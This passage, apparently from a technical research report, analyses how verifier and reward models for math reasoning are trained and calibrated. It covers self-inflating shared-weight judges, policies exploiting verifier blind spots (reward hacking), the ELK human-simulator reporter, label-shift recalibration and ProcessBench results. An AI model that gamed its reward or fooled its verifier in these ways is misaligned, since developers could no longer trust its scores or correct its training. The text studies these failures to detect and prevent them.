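The first part changes which solutions y the model writes. The second raises the scores of solutions it already writes, and on an unanchored item no label counteracts that increase. Developers can remove the second part by treating the score as a constant, but policy updates still change the weights that the policy and verifier share. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, treated the score as a constant when training an image generator that judged its own images. On a fixed set of good and bad images, the judge's AUROC fell to 0.630, while a judge with frozen weights stayed at 0.812.

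The policy can also exploit a fixed verifier by finding solutions that the verifier already overrates. The generator's score on GenEval, an outside test of image quality, fell by 9.4 points with the shared judge and still fell by 7.6 points with the frozen one, so most of the damage did not require the judge to change.

| Arrangement | Undirected change | Self-inflation | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
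| Separate verifier, frozen | no | no | yes |
| Separate verifier, co-trained | yes | no | yes |
| Shared weights | yes | yes | yes |

A co-trained separate verifier is less well protected than the table suggests. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a reward model that developers periodically retrain on the policy's latest outputs, so the policy influences what the reward model learns. Standard training ignores this influence, and the policy can end up exploiting a blind spot that retraining makes worse. In the paper's small-scale experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true scores. Unanchored items have no true scores to retrain on, which seems likely to aggravate the problem.

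### An older form of the worry

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes much the same problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after a given plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond but the cameras still appear to show it. The predictor may represent the theft internally, so the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

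People can label the answers only in situations they understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope it generalises. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator works out the answer from what the predictor represents, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. When people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. They differ when a plan is complicated enough to fool a person, which is when the developers most need the truth.

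The direct translator corresponds to Verifier A in the example above, and the human simulator to Verifier B. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the reporter would generalise honestly. They reject any training strategy for which they can describe a believable failure, so their argument shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is.

Later experiments are mildly encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear classifiers applied to the models' middle-layer activations could usually recover the right answer. A verifier might likewise internally represent an error that its score doesn't reflect, although a model trained to err on cue differs from one that never learned to check a hard argument.

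### The reply

Verifier B has to check validity on easy problems, check plausibility on hard ones, and tell the two apart, whereas verifier A only has to check validity. If training tends to produce simpler rules, it should produce something closer to A.

This is a good objection to B as described, but a simpler rule causes the same problem. Suppose Verifier C accepts any plausible solution, whatever the problem's difficulty. If wrong solutions to easy problems nearly always look wrong, C fits the anchored items well without checking any arguments. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* likewise allows for cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. Developers can rule out C by including convincing wrong solutions to easy problems among the anchored items. The strength of the argument from simplicity therefore depends on how varied the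 mistakes in the training data are.

A stronger reply is that hard solutions reuse many of the steps found in easy ones, so correcting the verifier on easy solutions should carry over to hard ones. Sun and colleagues' results support this. A verifier exactly like B would have weighted every plausible answer equally and gained little over majority voting, but their best verifier clearly beat majority voting on hard problems. Shared steps cannot help, though, with a kind of mistake that appears only in hard solutions.

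A separately trained verifier does not share the policy's reward, which removes self-inflation, but the policy can still exploit the verifier's errors. Defenders of transfer can fairly reply that training can reinforce an overrated solution only after the policy produces it, and that such solutions may stay rare if the verifier is good and the run is short.

### What each view predicts

On hard problems with withheld answers, the two views predict different results.

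| Measurement | If judgement transfers | If errors collect |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC as the difficulty gap widens | falls slowly | falls sharply, while AUROC on anchored items stays high |
| Verifiers with equal anchored loss | mostly agree on hard solutions | disagree more as the gap widens |
| Reward and correctness on hard problems during training | rise together | reward rises while correctness stalls or falls |
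| Wrong solutions among those with the highest scores | stay rare | become more common as training continues |

If a co-trained verifier's scores on a fixed set of hard solutions stay steady while reward and correctness diverge on new solutions, the policy is probably exploiting the verifier.

When answers to hard problems are unavailable, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests also scoring the policy's outputs with verifiers it never trained against. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score from a weak training verifier rose sharply while the score from a stronger panel improved much less, which is the pattern that would cause concern. But a panel can miss errors that its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, so a panel built from the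 policy's own base model would be a poor check. Checking outputs against withheld answers avoids the problem of shared errors, provided the policy does not behave differently on problems whose answers somebody knows.

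## Whether good ranking on hard problems comes with good calibration

A verifier can rank solutions as accurately on hard problems as on easy ones and still score them much too high on the hard ones. This can happen just because the policy solves hard problems less often, even if the verifier makes no new kind of mistake.

### When only the share of correct solutions changes

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, whatever the difficulty, and the policy is right 70% of the time on easy problems and 10% of the time on hard ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 solutions at each level.

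| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 700 | 100 |
| Correct and accepted | 560 | 80 |
| Incorrect and accepted | 30 | 90 |
| Accepted solutions that are correct | 95% | 47% |

Bayes' rule gives the last row. If q is the share of solutions that are correct, and a and b are the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions, then

P(correct | accepted) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

AUROC compares correct solutions with incorrect ones however many there are of each, so it is the same in both columns.

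The calculation is simpler in odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being incorrect. Acceptance multiplies the odds by a/b, which is 8 here. On easy problems the odds rise from 7/3 to 18.7, and on hard problems from 1/9 to 0.89.

The same reasoning works for scores. If a score s is calibrated where a share p of solutions is correct, the calibrated score s′ where the share is q satisfies

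log[s′/(1 − s′)] = log[s/(1 − s)] + log[q/(1 − q)] − log[p/(1 − p)]

*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) gives an equivalent formula, which lenders use to adjust estimated probabilities of default. When the share correct falls from 70% to 10%, every log-odds score drops by 3.04, which divides the odds by 21. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.83, 0.95 becomes 0.48, and 0.5 becomes 0.05, but the order of the scores does not change.

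Better training on easy problems would not remove the need for this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even an ideal classifier, perfectly calibrated on its original data, needs correcting when the share of each class changes.

Small errors on easy problems can also become large ones on hard problems. Suppose the verifier gives 0.97 to easy solutions that are correct 95% of the time. After the correction, it gives 0.61 to solutions that are correct 48% of the time, so the error grows from 0.02 to 0.13. The error in log-odds stays the same, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows in general.

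Tools that flag invented references in academic papers have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of such tools, treats about 2% as a realistic rate of invented references. It estimates that, at that rate, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool would be right. Varying the rate from 1% to 5% changes this figure but hardly changes which tools perform best.

### When acceptance rates change too

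The correction assumes label shift, which means that scores for correct solutions have the same distribution on hard problems as on easy ones, and so do scores for incorrect solutions. The correction also needs the share of solutions to the hard problems that are correct, which nobody knows for open problems.

Under label shift, developers can estimate that share without any labels. In the example, the verifier accepts 17% of hard solutions, so 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.17, which gives q = 0.1. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a method that uses the whole range of scores.

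If the acceptance rates have changed, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose that on hard problems the verifier accepts 60% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones. If 10% of solutions are correct, it accepts 33% of all solutions, and 18% of those are correct. Someone who assumes the old rates would estimate that 33% of all solutions and 80% of accepted ones are correct, and couldn't detect the mistake from the acceptance figures alone.

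*Variation in Verification* (2025) and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) both report that acceptance rates vary with difficulty. AUROC offers a partial check for label shift. Tasche points out that label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so a different AUROC on hard problems, such as the example's drop from 0.85 to 0.65, rules label shift out. However, an unchanged AUROC doesn't prove label shift, and measuring AUROC on hard problems requires labels.

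### A judge calibrated once and then frozen

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured a verifier's ranking and calibration on a policy's own solutions during training. The verifier is a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter language model. It reads a problem and a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing out any reasoning.

To calibrate it, they used 1,024 labelled answers to MATH problems, written by four other models. About 36% of the answers were correct. They fitted two numbers, a and b, in

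log-odds of score = a × (log-odds of raw probability) + b

This method is called Platt scaling. The fit gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which is nearly a pure shift in log-odds, the same form as the correction above. They then froze the judge and used its scores to train Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model.

One run used 5,584 problems from levels 3 to 5 of the MATH training set and lasted 100 steps. Another used only the 1,758 of those problems that the untrained policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts, and lasted 50 steps. Each had a comparison run that used known answers as the reward.

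| | All 5,584 problems | 1,758 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.89 |
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.11 |
| Average score minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | +0.11 |
| MATH500 accuracy before training | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| After training with the judge | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| After training with known answers | 76.9% | 75.3% |

On the full set, the judge's scores were slightly too low, but the policy trained on them performed about as well as the one trained on known answers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better. A run with random rewards gained only 0.65 points, so the judge's scores were responsible for most of the improvement.

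On the hard problems, the average score was 0.28, but only 17% of solutions were correct. The judge-trained policy still improved by 1.9 points on MATH500 (interval 0.2 to 3.8), although there was no random-reward run on these problems for comparison. It finished 1.2 points behind the policy trained on known answers (interval 2.9 behind to 0.5 ahead). Its accuracy on the training problems over the last ten steps was also lower, at 19.6% against 23.0%. Agnihotri and Kapoor consider this shortfall real, though they note that the MATH500 difference is not statistically significant.

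ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average score and accuracy. Here both are 0.11, so the scores were too high almost throughout their range. Lowering every score by the same amount could remove much of this error.

A rough calculation suggests that the smaller share of correct solutions explains most of it. On the calibration answers, the judge's AUROC was 0.877 and 36% of the answers were correct. If its log-odds scores follow bell curves of equal width for correct and incorrect answers, these figures imply average scores of about 0.63 for correct answers and 0.21 for incorrect ones. With 17% correct, the overall average would be 0.17 × 0.63 + 0.83 × 0.21 = 0.28, which is what Agnihotri and Kapoor observed. The same curves imply that a cut-off of 0.5 would accept 68% of correct solutions and 12% of incorrect ones, compared with the reported 65% and 9–10%.

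This is only one case, and the bell curves are an assumption. But it fits the view that the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones about as well on hard problems as on its calibration data, and that its scores on the hard problems were too high because fewer solutions were right.

Label shift doesn't explain the judge's results on programming problems. Before calibration, 87% of the MATH answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct. Overall, 60% of the programming answers were correct, against 36% of the MATH answers, so under label shift the share correct among programming answers scored above 0.9 should have been about 95%, but it was 74%. Agnihotri and Kapoor's explanation is that a judge that reads code without running it can miss cases where the program fails.

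The study has important limits as evidence on transfer from easy problems. It is a preprint from FuturixAI, which built the judge, and it used one training run per reward. The calibration labels covered MATH problems of mixed difficulty, not just easy ones. The "hard" problems were hard for the policy, but the judge was about fifteen times larger and may have found many of them easy. Sun and colleagues restricted their labels to easy problems but did not test calibration.

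### Process reward models that overestimate success

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found larger errors in PRMs. Their main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from Zhang and colleagues, on partial solutions by six policies. They compared the PRM's score at each point with the policy's chance of success from there, which they estimated by Monte Carlo from eight of the policy's own completions. This tests how well the score predicts whether a given policy will reach the right answer, which is different from predicting whether a finished solution is correct.

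They also fine-tuned the PRM to correct its scores, using each policy's solutions to 500 problems from the MATH training set. The table gives the ECE on MATH500 and on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, before and after fine-tuning.

| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
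| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The errors were mostly overestimates, and for five of the six policies they were larger on AIME than on MATH500. Park and colleagues say that overestimation is worse for weaker policies. That holds on MATH500, where the two Llama models had the largest errors, but on AIME the weakest policy had the smallest error.

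Some of the overestimation is unavoidable because the original PRM's input doesn't identify the policy generating the solution. A strong policy may have a good chance of correctly finishing a partial solution that a weak policy would almost always get wrong.

The correction is the best evidence here that calibration can transfer to harder problems, since it was useful on AIME without any AIME labels. Simpler methods that map each score to a new one, fitted on the same MATH problems, generally did poorly on AIME. We would expect this when the share of correct solutions changes, because a fixed map converts a score of 0.8 to the same value on every problem. A fine-tuned PRM also takes the problem as input, so it can learn to give lower scores when the problem looks difficult.

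However, low ECE on AIME is weak evidence on its own. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, so a verifier could get a low ECE by scoring every partial solution near zero.

Language models' stated confidence in their own answers shows a similar pattern. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one training method left a model underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident by 23 points on the harder MinervaMath.

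### When miscalibration does harm

Best-of-N selection and GRPO use only the relative scores within a problem, so adding the same error to every score does no harm. A constant shift in log-odds keeps the scores in the same order, but it does not cancel exactly in GRPO because it moves middling scores more than extreme ones.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison judge is consistent with this. It used the same 27-billion-parameter base model as their main judge, without the special training, and they calibrated it on the same answers. Its ECE during the full run was about twice the main judge's (0.141 against 0.074), but its AUROC was almost as good (0.943 against 0.956). The policy trained on its scores reached 75.5%, compared with 76.8% for the main judge. The interval for that difference includes zero but also allows a gap of up to 3.1 points.

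A compressed margin, meaning a smaller difference between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions, can cause more trouble. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes up for it only if all differences between scores shrink together. Let d be the margin, w the standard deviation among solutions that are equally correct or incorrect, and q the share correct. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct solution over an incorrect one is

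d / √(w² + q(1 − q)d²)

With q = 0.25 and w = 0.1, a margin of 0.8 gives 2.2, while a margin of 0.05 gives 0.5. At the smaller margin, most of the differences in advantage are unrelated to correctness.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The margin between the rewards for correct and incorrect solutions therefore directly affects the size of the updates. On the hard problems, correct solutions got an average reward of 0.73 and incorrect ones 0.41, a margin of 0.32, compared with 1 if the rewards had been based on known answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation in which GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled, so leaving out the division can substantially affect learning on those problems.

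Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the small margin on overconfidence, but the rewards also included partial credit for the steps before the first error. The reward was p + (1 − p) × 0.5 × progress, where p is the judge's probability. If a correct solution had p = 0.6, an incorrect one had p = 0.2, and both had a progress score of 0.5, their rewards would be 0.7 and 0.4. Partial credit alone would cut the margin from 0.4 to 0.3.

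Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks perfectly can train a policy very slowly if its scores for the policy's likely outputs are too close together. The same reward model can separate one policy's outputs well and another's poorly. A verifier may therefore score solutions to easy problems far apart but solutions to hard problems too close together, even if it ranks them correctly.

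For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the margin is its acceptance rate for correct solutions minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of GRPO in which training improves the policy whenever the margin is positive, and a smaller margin mainly slows the improvement. They found the same boundary at zero when they added artificial errors to the rewards in a programming task. In the example at the start of this section, the margin is 0.7 on both easy and hard problems, so training would help on both despite the poor calibration.

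Their analysis makes the strong assumption that all incorrect solutions are equally likely to be accepted. Verifier B from the previous section accepts every correct solution and 87.5% of incorrect ones, so the difference between the two rates is positive. Correctness still falls in Moya and colleagues' calculation, because B always accepts the most common kind of wrong solution.

Weighted voting is more sensitive than group-relative training to adding the same amount to every score, because this helps whichever answer has more solutions. In the robot problem from the first section, adding more than 0.31 to every score would make the wrong answer win.

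Poor calibration on hard problems affects thresholds even more. Suppose developers fine-tune a policy on every solution the verifier accepts from the first table's 1,000 solutions to easy problems and 1,000 to hard ones. They would keep 760 solutions, 120 of them wrong. Hard problems would contribute only 22% of the solutions kept but 75% of the wrong ones. Any method that compares scores across problems has this weakness, including one that picks the most reliable answers from a large mixed set.

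Stopping rules also depend on the numbers being right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

log(0.01) / log(1 − p), rounded up

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.17 of being correct, it takes 25 attempts to reduce the chance of having no correct solution to 1%. Someone who relied on a score of 0.28 would stop at 15 attempts, when that chance is still 6%.

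Park and colleagues tested a rule like this with up to 64 solutions per problem. On MATH500, the uncorrected PRM scores were so inflated that the rule allotted about one solution per problem. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 23% of the problems, no better than with a single attempt, whereas best-of-64 solved 48%. With corrected scores, it solved 46% using 64% as many solutions as best-of-64. On AIME, the corrected rule used at least 90% as many solutions as best-of-64 for every policy, so it reduced sampling very little.

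In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule. Their verifier rates two solutions at a time from 0 to 10, and the policy generates more only if the verifier judges both wrong. With solutions from Qwen3-32B, this method reached 77% on AIME 2025 and used 25% fewer tokens than majority voting. They describe the ratings as calibrated, but much of their evidence is that correct and incorrect solutions get clearly different ratings. That is a sign of good ranking, but a verifier can rank well and still rate too many wrong solutions highly enough to stop the search.

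### What a hundred labelled hard answers can do

Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating their judge on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but they had not yet tried this on hard mathematics. Refitting the two calibration numbers on 100 labels reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090 on programming problems and from 0.088 to 0.075 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Simple statistics show what to expect from a sample of this size. If the true accuracy is 17%, the standard error of an estimate from n independent answers is

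√(0.17 × 0.83 / n)

With 100 labeled solutions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. Developers can compute the average score without labels, so they can measure it on as many solutions as they like. A gap of 11 points between average score and accuracy, like the one Agnihotri and Kapoor found, is 2.9 standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect it about 83% of the time. To detect a gap of 5 points with 80% probability, developers would need about 440 labels.

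The sample also provides an estimate of the share of correct solutions, which the log-odds correction needs. With a share of 17% instead of 36%, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.77. The right value would be 0.63 if the true share were at the bottom of the 95% interval, and 0.84 if it were at the top. That precision might be enough for deciding how many solutions to generate, but not for a rule that accepts only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right.

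A hundred labels are much less informative about whether the acceptance rates have changed. Only about 17 of the solutions would be correct, so an estimated acceptance rate of 65% for correct solutions would have a standard error of 12 percentage points. A fall from 80% to 65% could easily go unnoticed. About 83 solutions would be incorrect, so the estimate of their acceptance rate would be more precise, with a standard error of about 3 points.

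These figures assume one answer from each of a hundred problems. The developers would need fewer reference answers if they labelled eight answers from each of twelve or thirteen problems, but answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the standard error would rise from 3.8 points to 6.6.

The labeled problems should also be a random sample of the hard ones. If developers label only the hard problems that experts can solve, the sample will probably be too easy, and the corrected scores will still be too high on the rest.

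The correction also becomes less accurate as the policy improves. If accuracy on the hard problems rose from 17% to 30% and nothing else changed, a solution with a corrected score of 0.5 would have a 68% chance of being right. Developers who use the scores as probabilities during training would need new labels on the current policy's solutions.

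## What harder problems change about the verifier's task

A problem can be harder to judge because its solution has more steps of a familiar kind, requires unfamiliar steps, or contains errors that are harder to see. A higher difficulty level or a lower share of correct solutions doesn't show which of these reasons applies. The difference matters because easy anchored items could prepare a verifier for long solutions and, with some effort, for hidden errors, but they help much less with unfamiliar steps.

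### More steps of a familiar kind

Suppose a verifier judges each step correctly 98% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it accepts a solution only if it judges every step correct. It would accept 90% of sound 5-step solutions (0.98⁵) but only 55% of sound 30-step solutions (0.98³⁰). To accept 90% of sound 30-step solutions, it would have to be right about 99.65% of steps, which means making about a sixth as many mistakes.

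Greater length does not make the verifier worse at rejecting flawed solutions. If exactly one of the 30 steps is wrong, the verifier accepts the solution only if it misses that error and passes the other 29 steps, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.98²⁹, or about 1%. For a 5-step solution with one wrong step, the probability is about 2%.

Assuming that a verifier's mistakes are independent is pessimistic here. If they cluster in certain solutions, as Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest, the verifier will accept more than 55% of the long sound solutions.

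Easy anchors work well for this kind of difficulty. Developers can measure per-step accuracy on short solutions, and they could combine several easy problems to make long solutions with known answers.

### Unfamiliar steps and hidden errors

If a hard solution uses a technique that never appears in easy problems, the anchored items contain no examples of that technique used well or badly. The verifier then has to rely on what its base model had already learned.

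A model that has learned a procedure can fail when the same problem appears in a different form. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks, some of which can run in parallel. They presented the same problems as code, as graphs and in ordinary language. Training on code or graphs often made models accurate in that form but did not reliably improve their performance in ordinary language. The models were solving problems rather than verifying solutions, and the problems were no harder in one form than another, but a verifier might have similar trouble with a familiar argument in unfamiliar notation.

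Hidden errors can occur in easy problems too. Dividing both sides of x² = x by x gives x = 1 and loses the solution x = 0, though every line looks reasonable. Developers could plant many such errors in easy solutions. It is less clear whether those would resemble the errors a strong policy makes on hard problems.

### How verifiers did on ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well verifiers find errors in solutions to problems from four sources: GSM8K, which contains school word problems; MATH, which is harder; and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which go up to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the 3,400 solutions, 400 for GSM8K and 1,000 for each of the other sources. Half of the solutions in each set have the right final answer.

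Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. Three experts judged each solution independently, and up to two more joined if those three disagreed. Although the experts could consult reference solutions, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions they judged, mostly because no three experts agreed.

The verifier has the same task as the experts. Its score is

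F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step, and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A verifier can't do well by accepting nearly everything. One model accepted every sound GSM8K solution but located the error in only 15.5% of flawed ones, and its F1 was 26.8.

The table shows F1 for four verifiers. Zheng and colleagues trained the PRM800K model, and Zhang and colleagues later trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The researchers prompted o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to look for errors.

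| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

These scores date from December 2024 and January 2025. They are useful for comparing verifiers of that period across levels of difficulty, but they are weak evidence of how well the best current models find errors.

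All four verifiers did worse as the problems got harder, and both parts of the score fell. Between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, the share of errors that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located fell from 72% to 55%, and the share of sound solutions it accepted fell from 96% to 83%.

Longer solutions explain only a small part of this. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps in the GSM8K set and 7.4 in the Omni-MATH set. The PRM800K model accepted 95.3% of the sound GSM8K solutions, which corresponds to about 99.1% accuracy per step if mistakes are independent. At that rate it would have accepted about 93% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, but it accepted 86%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B predicts 95%, but it accepted 83%. So both models also judged individual steps less accurately on the Omni-MATH set.

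### Why the fall is not a clean test of transfer

Each row of the table could be read as showing how a verifier performs as problems get further from its anchors. The PRM800K model was trained only on MATH problems, and its largest drop, 12 points, comes between MATH and OlympiadBench, where o1-mini loses less than 2 points. We would expect this pattern if a verifier makes more errors on problems outside the set it has labels for.

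But the solutions change along with the problems. Zheng and colleagues excluded the less accurate models when they collected solutions to OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH problems, so the remaining errors may have been harder to spot. The expert labels are also less certain for these harder problems. The first three experts agreed on 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions that stayed in the benchmark, compared with 48% for Omni-MATH.

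Comparing rows is even harder because the verifiers differ in base model, training problems and labels. Zhang and colleagues removed the difference in base model by training several PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Step labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
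| Larger language model (new data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The middle two rows use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The verifier with Monte Carlo labels scored 13 points higher than the other on GSM8K but 16 points lower on Omni-MATH. Someone choosing among the four verifiers by GSM8K score would have picked one of the two worst on Omni-MATH.

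A likely reason is that Monte Carlo labels become less accurate on hard problems. A model may fail to solve a hard problem even from a sound step, and the step then counts as wrong. Consistent with this, the verifier trained on the new Monte Carlo labels accepted 91% of sound solutions on GSM8K but only 54% on Omni-MATH. The verifier trained on labels from the larger model accepted 99% on GSM8K and 95% on Omni-MATH.

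The training method matters too. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used PRM800K and the same base model, but trained the verifier to identify calculation errors and inconsistencies before scoring each step. Another language model labeled the error types. The verifier's average F1 was 65.2, compared with 56.5 for the PRM800K model in the table, and they report their largest gain on Omni-MATH.

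Poorly chosen thresholds explain little of the drop in performance on harder problems, at least in the one family of PRMs where this can be checked. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for Skywork-PRM-7B where it gave the best F1 on GSM8K, 70.8. With that threshold, the model's F1 on Omni-MATH was 21.0. The best threshold for Omni-MATH raised it only to 23.1, so a correction that moves all of the model's scores up or down together would have recovered little of the loss.

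A clean test would be to train two verifiers from the same base model with equally good labels, one on easy problems only and the other on all levels, and compare them on the same hard solutions. These tables include no such comparison, because none of the training sets was limited to easy problems.

### Right answers with wrong steps

ProcessBench also shows that a known final answer becomes a less reliable guide to the quality of a solution. The experts found a wrong step in the following shares of solutions whose final answer was right:

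| Source | Right final answers | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

These rates apply to open models from 2024, and stronger models may reason more carefully. But the rise was consistent across the models that wrote the solutions.

If developers obtain answers to some hard problems and use them as anchors, the labels will accurately show whether a solution's final answer is right, but not always whether its reasoning is sound. On problems like those in Omni-MATH, about half of the solutions labeled correct would have unsound reasoning. Negative labels would still be trustworthy, since fewer than 1% of solutions had a wrong answer but no step that the experts considered wrong.

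False positive labels are the more dangerous kind because a verifier trained on them learns to accept flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect can be. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in about 3 of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. A PRM trained from the same base model on human labels located it in about 73.

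Part of this difference arises because the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels is worse at detecting errors in general. The reported totals imply that when flawed solutions had wrong final answers, it located about 5.5% of errors, while the other PRM located about 31%. When the final answers were right, the rates fell to 1.2% and 28%, a much larger relative drop for the first PRM.

A hard problem with a known answer is a weaker anchor for calibration than an easy one, unless someone also checks the steps. A proof usually has no final answer to compare.

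### Accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones

*Variation in Verification* separates the two kinds of mistake. Fifteen language models each solved problems and judged solutions by all fifteen, writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, and others on general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the paper measures a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models.

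As problems got harder, the verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no steady trend. The 98% example produces roughly the same pattern, but the paper explains it mainly by how the models judged solutions rather than by length. They tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution's. On hard problems their own answer was more often wrong, which led them to reject correct solutions. In the hard group, the verifier's reasoning contained this kind of mistake for 39.1% of wrongly rejected solutions.

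That leaves most of the wrong rejections unexplained. Some may have been justified, because the study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. Solutions to problems like those in OlympiadBench, one of the study's sources, can reach the right answer through flawed steps, and a verifier that rejected them for those steps would be scored as wrong.

The steady rejection rate in *Variation in Verification* may not mean that verifiers find errors equally well on hard problems. *Variation in Verification* gives a verifier credit for rejecting a wrong solution even if its reason is mistaken, so a model that can't follow a hard argument and objects to a correct step will still score well on wrong solutions. ProcessBench gives credit only for identifying the right step, and there the verifiers' success on flawed solutions fell with difficulty.

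The strength of the model writing the solutions had a larger effect on how often verifiers rejected wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

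This result matters for training because the margin between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions can't exceed the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects. For Qwen2.5-72B, this margin was therefore at most 0.68 when the weaker model wrote the solutions and at most 0.17 when the stronger one did. Errors on the same problems could become much harder for a verifier to catch just because a better model is solving them.

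On mathematical problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's accuracy rose almost linearly with its own ability to solve problems. But on problems that models solved only 10–30% of the time, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The main comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025 that had no special training as verifiers. They show how the task changes with difficulty but do not test what a verifier learns from easy anchors.

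### Measuring the difficulty gap

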